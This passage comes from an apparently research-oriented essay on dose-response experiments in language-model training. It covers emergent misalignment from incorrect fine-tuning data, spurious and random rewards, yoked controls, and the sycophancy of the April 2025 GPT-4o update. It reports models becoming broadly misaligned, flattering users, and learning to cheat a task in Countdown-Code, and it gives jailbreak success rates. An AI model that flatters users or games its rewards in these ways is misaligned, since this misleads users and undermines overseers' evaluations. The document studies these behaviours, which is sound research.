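They also report data for health, the subject where Wang and colleagues found the earliest onset. But in their table of harmful answers, the health figures are identical to the finance figures. This is probably a copying error, because their text says that subtle errors made the answers less aligned in finance but not in health. The health figures therefore can't be compared with Wang and colleagues' results, which is the comparison that would matter most.

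The zeros are weak evidence of a threshold. A rate of 2.3% matches one harmful answer in 44, so each figure may be based on a few dozen answers. Zero harmful answers out of 44 is compatible with a true rate of almost 7%. The ratio of wrong to correct examples triples from each dose to the next, going from 1:9 to 9:1. In the legal models trained on obvious errors, the log-odds rose by 2.9 between the last two doses. A straight line through those two points predicts a rate of 0.1% at the 50% dose, which such a small test could not distinguish from zero. A steep logistic curve therefore fits these models without a threshold.

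In the same paper, the quality of the code itself changed more gradually. At the five doses, 3%, 5%, 10%, 29% and 49% of answers to coding questions were poor or dangerous. The wrong examples clearly changed these models, even though the test for general misalignment detected nothing. These figures show no break at 50% correct data, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as a critical threshold.

They also describe the low doses inconsistently, calling the effects of 10–25% wrong data insignificant in one place and dramatic in another. For misalignment, the table supports "insignificant". They trained three seeds per dose but don't report the spread, and their point for fully correct data is the original GPT-4o without any fine-tuning, so it can't serve as a zero-dose control. No single percentage in either paper is a safe limit for incorrect data, because Dubiński and colleagues found high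 rates at a 20% share of insecure code when the prompt resembled the training data.

### Where reversals come from

A reversal needs at least two effects that respond differently to the dose. They may compete directly, as when optimisation first improves the gold reward and then harms it. A behaviour may also saturate and then decline because further training damages the model's general ability. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward bad advice, later checkpoints were more misaligned but also less coherent, so they reported the last checkpoint with less than 5% incoherent answers. If they had kept training and counted incoherent answers as harmless, they could have seen measured misalignment rise and then fall.

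The effect of a dose can also depend on what happens afterwards. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained one-billion-parameter Olmo models on C4, a filtered collection of web text, and added posts from the forum 4chan as toxic data. The toxic share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two seeds at each level. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so its loss can't explain the results, but models with more toxic data also trained on more text overall, from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

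Without steering, the models' output became more toxic as the toxic share rose. Li and colleagues then steered the models away from toxicity by shifting the activity of 30 attention heads (components that pass information between words) while the models generated text. With steering, toxicity fell as the toxic share rose to about 10%, then increased at higher shares. Steering isn't training, but a developer who steers every model before release would see this second pattern.

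Li and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier to remove. Simple classifiers did recognise toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of the model with 25% toxic data than from that of the model with none. Two steady effects are enough to produce the curve. Suppose each percentage point of toxic data adds 0.05 to the log-odds of a toxic reply, while steering takes away an amount that grows with the toxic share $d$ but levels off:

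$$z(d)=z_0+0.05\,d-s\,(1-e^{-0.15\,d})$$

In this invented example, toxicity is lowest at a share of 10% under strong steering ($s=1.5$) but rises throughout under weak steering ($s=0.3$). This gives a testable prediction that stronger steering should move the low point to a higher share. The real experiment used two seeds per share, so the exact position of its low point is uncertain, and a difference between neighbouring shares could be due to chance.

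### What a reversal refutes

Suppose that reward weights of 0, 1 and 2 give flattery rates of 5%, 25% and 10%, with enough runs to trust the differences. Then more of this reward does not always yield more flattery. There is still good evidence that the reward influences flattery, because the experimenter set the weights and the rate changed both times the weight did. The drop at weight 2 is also evidence against attributing the results solely to some other factor whose effect only grows with the dose.

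For a model trained at a weight of 2, halving the weight would increase flattery, although removing the reward would reduce it. An experiment that compared only weights of 0 and 2 would reveal only a small effect, not the large one in between.

Two doses cannot reveal a peak, and three reveal one only if the result is higher at the middle dose than at the other two. In the experiment with discarded biographies, three correct measurements can still miss the reversal, because accuracy rises steadily across 320,000, 640,000 and 720,000 biographies and falls steadily across 320,000, 800,000 and 1,280,000.

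### Testing for a peak

When researchers fit a quadratic, $a+bd+cd^2$, to the rate at each dose $d$, a significant negative $c$ shows only that the curve bends downwards. They often take it as evidence of a peak, but a curve that levels off also bends downwards. For example, rates of 5%, 20%, 28%, 31% and 32% at doses 0 to 4 never fall, yet the best-fitting quadratic has a significant negative $c$ ($p=0.016$) and peaks at a dose of 3.4, inside the tested range. The peak comes from the formula, because every quadratic with a negative $c$ has one.

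A better test fits separate slopes below and above a proposed turning point. It supports a peak only if the slope is reliably positive at lower doses and reliably negative at higher ones. If the true curve never falls, a test at the usual 5% level will wrongly find a negative slope at most 5% of the time, and also requiring a positive slope can't raise the risk of a false peak above that. In the example with five rates, the slope above the turning point would be positive, so the test would correctly find no peak.

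This guarantee fails if the experimenter picks the turning point from the same data. In an experiment with five arms, one run each and no effect, the highest rate falls in one of the three inner arms 60% of the time. If the experimenter splits the data there, the rates will almost always rise towards the split and fall away from it. The experimenter can avoid this by finding the turning point with pilot runs and testing it with new ones. Each slope uses only part of the data, so the test needs more runs than a test for an overall trend. It can also miss a narrow peak by averaging over it. An experimenter who suspects such a peak should train extra runs there and at a dose on each side.

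### Explaining a shape after seeing it

Almost any dose-response curve can be explained. A rising rate can mean that the signal reinforced the behaviour, and a flat one that normalisation removed the dose or the behaviour was already at its ceiling. A jump can mean that the dose crossed a threshold, and a reversal that a competing effect took over. Each of these happens in real experiments, but a researcher who would accept any curve as support for the same causal explanation can't use the curve's shape to test it.

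General knowledge about learning curves doesn't narrow the choice of curve much. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) reviewed how machine-learning performance depends on the amount of training data. They conclude that no universal model describes the curves, many of which improve smoothly while some get worse with more data. Plots against the number of input variables can be U-shaped or more complicated. Viering and Loog recommend trying several formulas and checking each on training-set sizes left out of the fit. A dose-response curve can be checked the same way, by fitting it to some arms and predicting the others.

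An explanation is also more credible if it correctly predicts something besides the curve it was proposed to explain. If damage to general ability causes a reversal, scores on unrelated tasks should fall at the same doses. If a competing reward causes it, removing that reward should make the curve rise throughout. The capacity theory passed a test of this kind when discarding biographies improved learning. Ding's theory passed one when removing the shared tendency prevented collapse, but it predicted poorly which networks would collapse. The evidence for its mechanism is therefore better than the evidence for its critical numbers.

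## From a causal effect to an explanation of the behaviour

A dose-response experiment can show that increasing a reward makes a behaviour more frequent. A functional explanation is the stronger claim that the model shows the behaviour because training favoured it for its effect on the reward or the loss. People give this kind of explanation when they say that a model flatters because flattery was rewarded.

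The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated a similar distinction in biology with a toy in which balls fall through layers with smaller and smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and in this toy they are all green. Shaking the toy brings green balls to the bottom, but only because they are small. Training can likewise increase a behaviour that merely accompanies whatever earned the reward.

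A functional explanation therefore needs evidence of a causal effect, and also evidence that the signal worked by favouring the behaviour, that the general effects of training don't account for the rise in the behaviour, and that the model in question received enough of the signal to noticeably affect how often it shows the behaviour.

### Cutting the link between behaviour and reward

To test whether a reward works by favouring a behaviour, an experimenter can keep the rewards but stop them from depending on the behaviour. Psychologists did this with animals in the 1960s. One dog could end electric shocks by pressing a panel, while a second dog, "yoked" to the first, received the same shocks whatever it did.

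Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, applied this design to pairs of copies of Qwen3-0.6B. Each copy played a text game in which it answered A or B twice. One copy earned a reward 90% of the time for answering B and then A, and 10% of the time for anything else. The other, yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Across eight pairs, the copies whose rewards depended on their answers gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 plays (99%), while the yoked copies gave it in 634 (15%).

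The amount of reward can't explain this gap, because it was the same for both copies. But the gap doesn't measure how much the reward increased the behaviour. Schulz had already trained the starting model to answer B and then A, so the reward mostly preserved a habit. Both copies also received a small penalty whenever they answered B first. For the yoked copies, no reward offset that penalty, and they ended up answering A both times in 58% of plays. Without the penalty, they might have kept more of the original habit.

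Schulz mainly wanted to know whether such training affects how fast a model later learns a new task. In all eight pairs, the copy whose rewards followed its answers learned faster, but it had also practised different answers from its twin. Copies that imitated those answers without receiving the rewards gained almost as much. A further experiment removed the difference in practised answers by fixing them in advance, so both copies trained on the same eight plays per update, with two rewards each. One copy always received the rewards after B and then A, and the other received them at random. The copy with the consistent rewards still learned the new task faster in all 16 pairs.

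Schulz proposes, but did not run, a graded version in which the experimenter reassigns rewards at random for a growing share of prompts. This would also suit the study of a behaviour rate. Shuffling the rewards among the answers to one prompt leaves their mean and standard deviation unchanged, so GRPO's normalisation can't cancel the change in dose. A shuffled answer has an expected advantage of zero. If flattering answers have an average advantage of $A$ without shuffling, shuffling a share $q$ of the prompts reduces it to

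$$(1-q)\,A$$

at the start of training. The number and size of the rewards stay the same in every arm. To study a flattery bonus alone, the experimenter would shuffle only the bonus and normalise it separately from the other rewards.

### Reversing what training favours

A reversed control keeps the kind and amount of training the same but favours the opposite behaviour. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, used one to study verbs that people normally use in only one of two forms. For example, English speakers say "donate the books to the library" but not "donate the library the books". They fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 on sentences with ten verbs that moderately favoured one form. They measured the model's preference by how much higher its surprisal was for the unusual form than for the usual one, in bits per word. The table gives averages over five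 seeds.

| Fine-tuning data | Change in preference for the usual form |
|---|---|
| Usual form three times as frequent | +0.73 |
| Both forms equally frequent | −0.43 |
| Unusual form three times as frequent | −0.29 |
| Balanced data for ten other verbs | +0.03 |

Extra training on sentences of this kind can't by itself explain changes in opposite directions, so the model must have responded to which form the data favoured.

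The sizes of the changes are harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues take the larger effect of the usual form as support for a linguistic theory in which hearing one form makes the other unacceptable. They also acknowledge that pretraining had already favoured the usual form, which may have made the preference easier to strengthen than to weaken. Tripling the unusual form had less effect than making the two forms equally frequent, perhaps because the unusual form can still be less frequent after tripling. If a verb normally takes the usual form in 80 of every 100 uses, tripling the other 20 gives only 60.

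Reversing the training signal as a control, as Blank and colleagues did by swapping preference labels, shows that the signal's direction matters, but it may not show which feature of the data the training favoured.

### Random rewards

Reinforcement learning can increase a behaviour that the reward doesn't favour at all. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several different rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, was 49.4% before training. The gains were as follows:

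| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the starting model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

With only the top row, a developer would probably have credited the whole gain to rewarding correct answers.

Part of the gain came from the model's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Before reinforcement learning, 65% of its answers contained code. These answers were correct 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Reinforcement learning with the coin-toss reward increased the share of answers with code to 95.6%, even though the reward did not favour code.

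Other model families responded differently:

| Model | Accuracy before training | Answers with code | Accuracy when made to start in Python | Response to spurious rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 65% | 64.4% | Large gains |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 92% | 22.2% | Gains from most, including wrong answers |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 0% | 15.2% | Little gain, or a loss |
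| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | 0% | 7.8% | Mostly flat |

Rewarding wrong answers increased the use of code in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where code helped, and reduced it in Qwen2.5-7B, where code hurt. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to correct, so rewarding them still reinforced mostly sound reasoning. That explanation can't apply to rewards assigned by coin toss, because they don't depend on the answer.

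Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of coin-toss rewards to clipping. GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of answers, and clipping stops these updates from changing a token's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, of its value when the batch began. A token with a probability of 10% can therefore rise only to 12%, but one at 90% can rise to 100%. As a result, random increases and decreases don't cancel out, and the model drifts towards what it already tends to do. When they removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains, although some seeds still improved by luck.

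They also varied how often the random reward arrived. Probabilities of 0.1%, 30%, 50% and 70% all eventually produced gains of about 15 to 20 points, while a probability of zero produced none. A reward that never arrives cannot favour any answer, so it is a true zero dose, unlike a random reward, which can still favour some answers even though it carries no information about the behaviour.

The explanation remains disputed. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the difference between Qwen and Llama but attributes it to test problems in Qwen's training data. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated test. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, Shao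 and colleagues found that rewards other than the one for correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that the problems it used for reinforcement learning don't appear among Qwen's listed sources. But memorised test questions would be enough to inflate the measured gain, even if Qwen had never seen those training problems.

Memorisation can't easily explain a later result on newly generated arithmetic problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of answers. One checkpoint was from the end of the model's main pretraining, and the other was from after 5 billion further tokens of more carefully selected data. The table gives the average gain in points.

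| Source of the answers | Earlier checkpoint trained | Later checkpoint trained |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | +2.9 | +13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the starting model affects the response. A random-reward control should therefore start from the same checkpoint as the runs it checks. It also needs several seeds, because results can vary widely between runs. With the earlier checkpoint's answers, the later checkpoint gained only 4.5 points on average over 16 runs, but its best run went from 13.5% to 80%.

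Subtracting the gain with random rewards from the gain with correct rewards doesn't necessarily isolate the effect of favouring correct answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains were 21.4 and 29.1 points, a difference of 7.7. But with correct rewards, the model's use of code rose and then fell as it got better at reasoning in words, whereas with random rewards it kept rising. The 29.1-point gain therefore can't simply be treated as the 21.4 points from random rewards plus the effect of favouring correct answers.

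### Effects of training in general

More training on harmless data can also change a model's behaviour. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems with six training methods, using 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. They tested how often the model's answers matched those of a narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic character. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the answers matched clearly more often at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, although solving mathematics problems demonstrates none of these traits.

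In an experiment on harmful advice, a zero-dose control would drift too, so comparing the other arms with that control instead of the untrained model would largely remove the effect of this general drift.

Two of the six methods, ORPO and one that added a KL penalty, showed no significant drift at any amount of training. ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference for some answers over others. Its rejected examples were unsafe answers, so the model learned something about safety as well as mathematics from the data. ORPO's stability is therefore weaker evidence about harmless data than the drift under supervised fine-tuning.

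The paper's results on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, are less consistent. Vennemeyer and colleagues write that supervised fine-tuning made models more vulnerable than most of the alternatives did. But averaged over five kinds of attack and all amounts of training on the mathematics problems, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 11.5% with the KL penalty. The steep rise they describe for supervised fine-tuning is clearest for one kind of attack at the largest amounts of training.

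Forgetting is one possible reason for general drift. Safety training comes late in a model's development, and further fine-tuning may partly overwrite it, making the model behave more like the pretrained one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for signs of this in Qwen models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. If forgetting were the main cause, the misaligned models and the pretrained model should give their most harmful answers to the same questions.

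The two models' scores were weakly correlated, at about 0.3 on two large sets of questions, so the pretrained model's scores accounted for only about 9% of the variation between questions. Even that may overstate the role of forgetting, because some questions probably get harmful answers from almost any model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues suggest comparing against a pretrained model from another family, which would test this. They also note that different fine-tuning datasets led to different patterns of misalignment, which wouldn't happen if fine-tuning simply returned the model to its pretrained state.

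Their most useful data for separating general from specific effects come from a chemistry forum. They fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human answers to the same questions. Both sets caused misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. The upvoted set works as a control and suggests some of the misalignment doesn't depend on bad advice. The difference between the two sets is better evidence that the model learned from the poor quality of the answers, though downvoted answers may also be ruder or shorter.

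Misalignment also increased as the models fitted their training data more closely. This is consistent with both explanations, since a model that trains for longer learns more from bad examples and may also forget more. To distinguish them, an experimenter could vary the share of downvoted answers while keeping the questions and the number of training steps fixed. Forgetting caused by the amount of training alone would raise misalignment above the untrained model's level by the same amount at every share, while learning from bad answers would make misalignment increase with the share.

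### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o gives two explanations for the model's flattery. The functional explanation is that a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, favoured agreeable replies. The other is that the main reward signal had become weaker, in which case flattery could increase even if the new signal didn't favour it.

The company reported no graded experiment that could distinguish between them. Comparing the old and new models can't distinguish between them either, because all the changes came in the same update. The company also said that its pre-release checks included no evaluation for sycophancy, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

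A sweep of the weight on the thumbs signal would show whether the signal affected flattery, but not why, because both explanations predict that flattery rises with the weight. A second sweep with shuffled ratings could distinguish them. For each prompt, the experimenter would compute thumbs scores for all the sampled replies, then randomly reassign the scores among those replies. The shuffled scores would no longer favour flattery but would still dilute the main reward, as an added reward can under group normalisation. OpenAI hasn't published enough about its training to show how strong the dilution was.

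These invented flattery rates show how the results might look:

| Weight of the thumbs signal | None | Half the actual weight | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scores | 5% | 12% | 22% |
| Shuffled scores | 5% | 6% | 8% |

Here 14 points of the 17-point increase at the actual weight depend on which replies received the high scores. The other 3 could come from dilution, or from the kind of drift that random rewards cause. If the two rows had been the same, the experiment would have supported the explanation that the main reward was weakened.

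The real scores might still be higher for replies with a trait that accompanies flattery, such as warmth or enthusiasm. To check, the experimenter could add a sweep in which flattering and non-flattering replies have the same average thumbs score but the scores otherwise vary as before. If flattery still rises with the weight, its own score advantage can't be the cause.

The main arms should all include the new memory handling and the fresher data, because the released model had them. OpenAI thought the combination of changes mattered, so a few extra arms should leave those two out. The thumbs signal might have a large effect in the full update and almost none by itself.

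### From an induced behaviour to a deployed model

Researchers often can't retrain a deployed model, so they induce the behaviour in another one, sometimes called a model organism by analogy with laboratory animals. This lets them set the dose, include controls and repeat the runs, which they can't do by inspecting a finished model. If the behaviour appears, the experiment shows that such a signal can produce it. A developer can also use the result to decide which signals to monitor, even before anyone knows what caused a past failure.

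Critics object that showing that something can produce a behaviour doesn't show that it did. The deployed model may have received a much smaller dose, started from a different checkpoint or acquired the behaviour in another way. Guo and colleagues concede that their own experiment, which fine-tunes GPT-2, shows that the model's preferences still respond to the frequency of each form, but not how it acquired them in pretraining. They consider it a stronger test to control the data from the beginning of training.

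The results with random rewards support this objection, since two checkpoints of the same model responded differently to identical training. In Countdown-Code, demonstrations of cheating led some models to cheat, but Qwen2.5-3B learned to cheat without them. An experiment can therefore identify a sufficient cause of a behaviour in one model without identifying what actually caused it in another.

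Even when the mechanism is the same, the dose may be too small to explain the behaviour. Suppose an experiment with a reward weight of 1 raises flattery from 5% to 51%, an increase of 3 in log-odds. A deployed model flatters 30% of the time, which is 2.1 higher in log-odds than the same 5% starting point, but its training used a weight of only 0.1. If log-odds rise linearly with the weight, a weight of 0.1 adds 0.3 and raises the rate from 5% to 6.6%. The reward can cause flattery, but it explains only about a seventh of this model's increase in log-odds.

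Developers could narrow the gap by measuring the dose the model received in the original run. If they keep the sampled replies and the score from each part of the reward, they can label the replies for flattery afterwards and calculate how much advantage flattering replies received at each stage. For supervised fine-tuning, they would count the examples that show the behaviour, the competing examples for similar prompts and the number of passes over each. They also need to know how often the model showed the behaviour at the checkpoint where that stage began, because the same signal spreads a common behaviour faster than a rare one. Outsiders can make these measurements only for models such as OLMo, whose developers publish the data and intermediate checkpoints.

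With this information, a developer can repeat the stage from its original checkpoint at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the actual dose. The arm at the actual dose tests whether the experiment reproduces the deployed model's behaviour. If the model in that arm flatters in 12% of replies and the deployed model does so in 30%, the experiment has probably left out something important. If the two rates agree, the difference between that arm and the zero-dose arm estimates how much the signal contributed to the deployed model's behaviour. Controls with shuffled rewards then show how much of that contribution came from the rewards favouring flattery.

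Removing a signal can also understate its role. If the thumbs ratings and the main reward would each have produced flattery on their own, removing only one might change almost nothing. The developer would have to weaken the two signals both separately and together to detect this.
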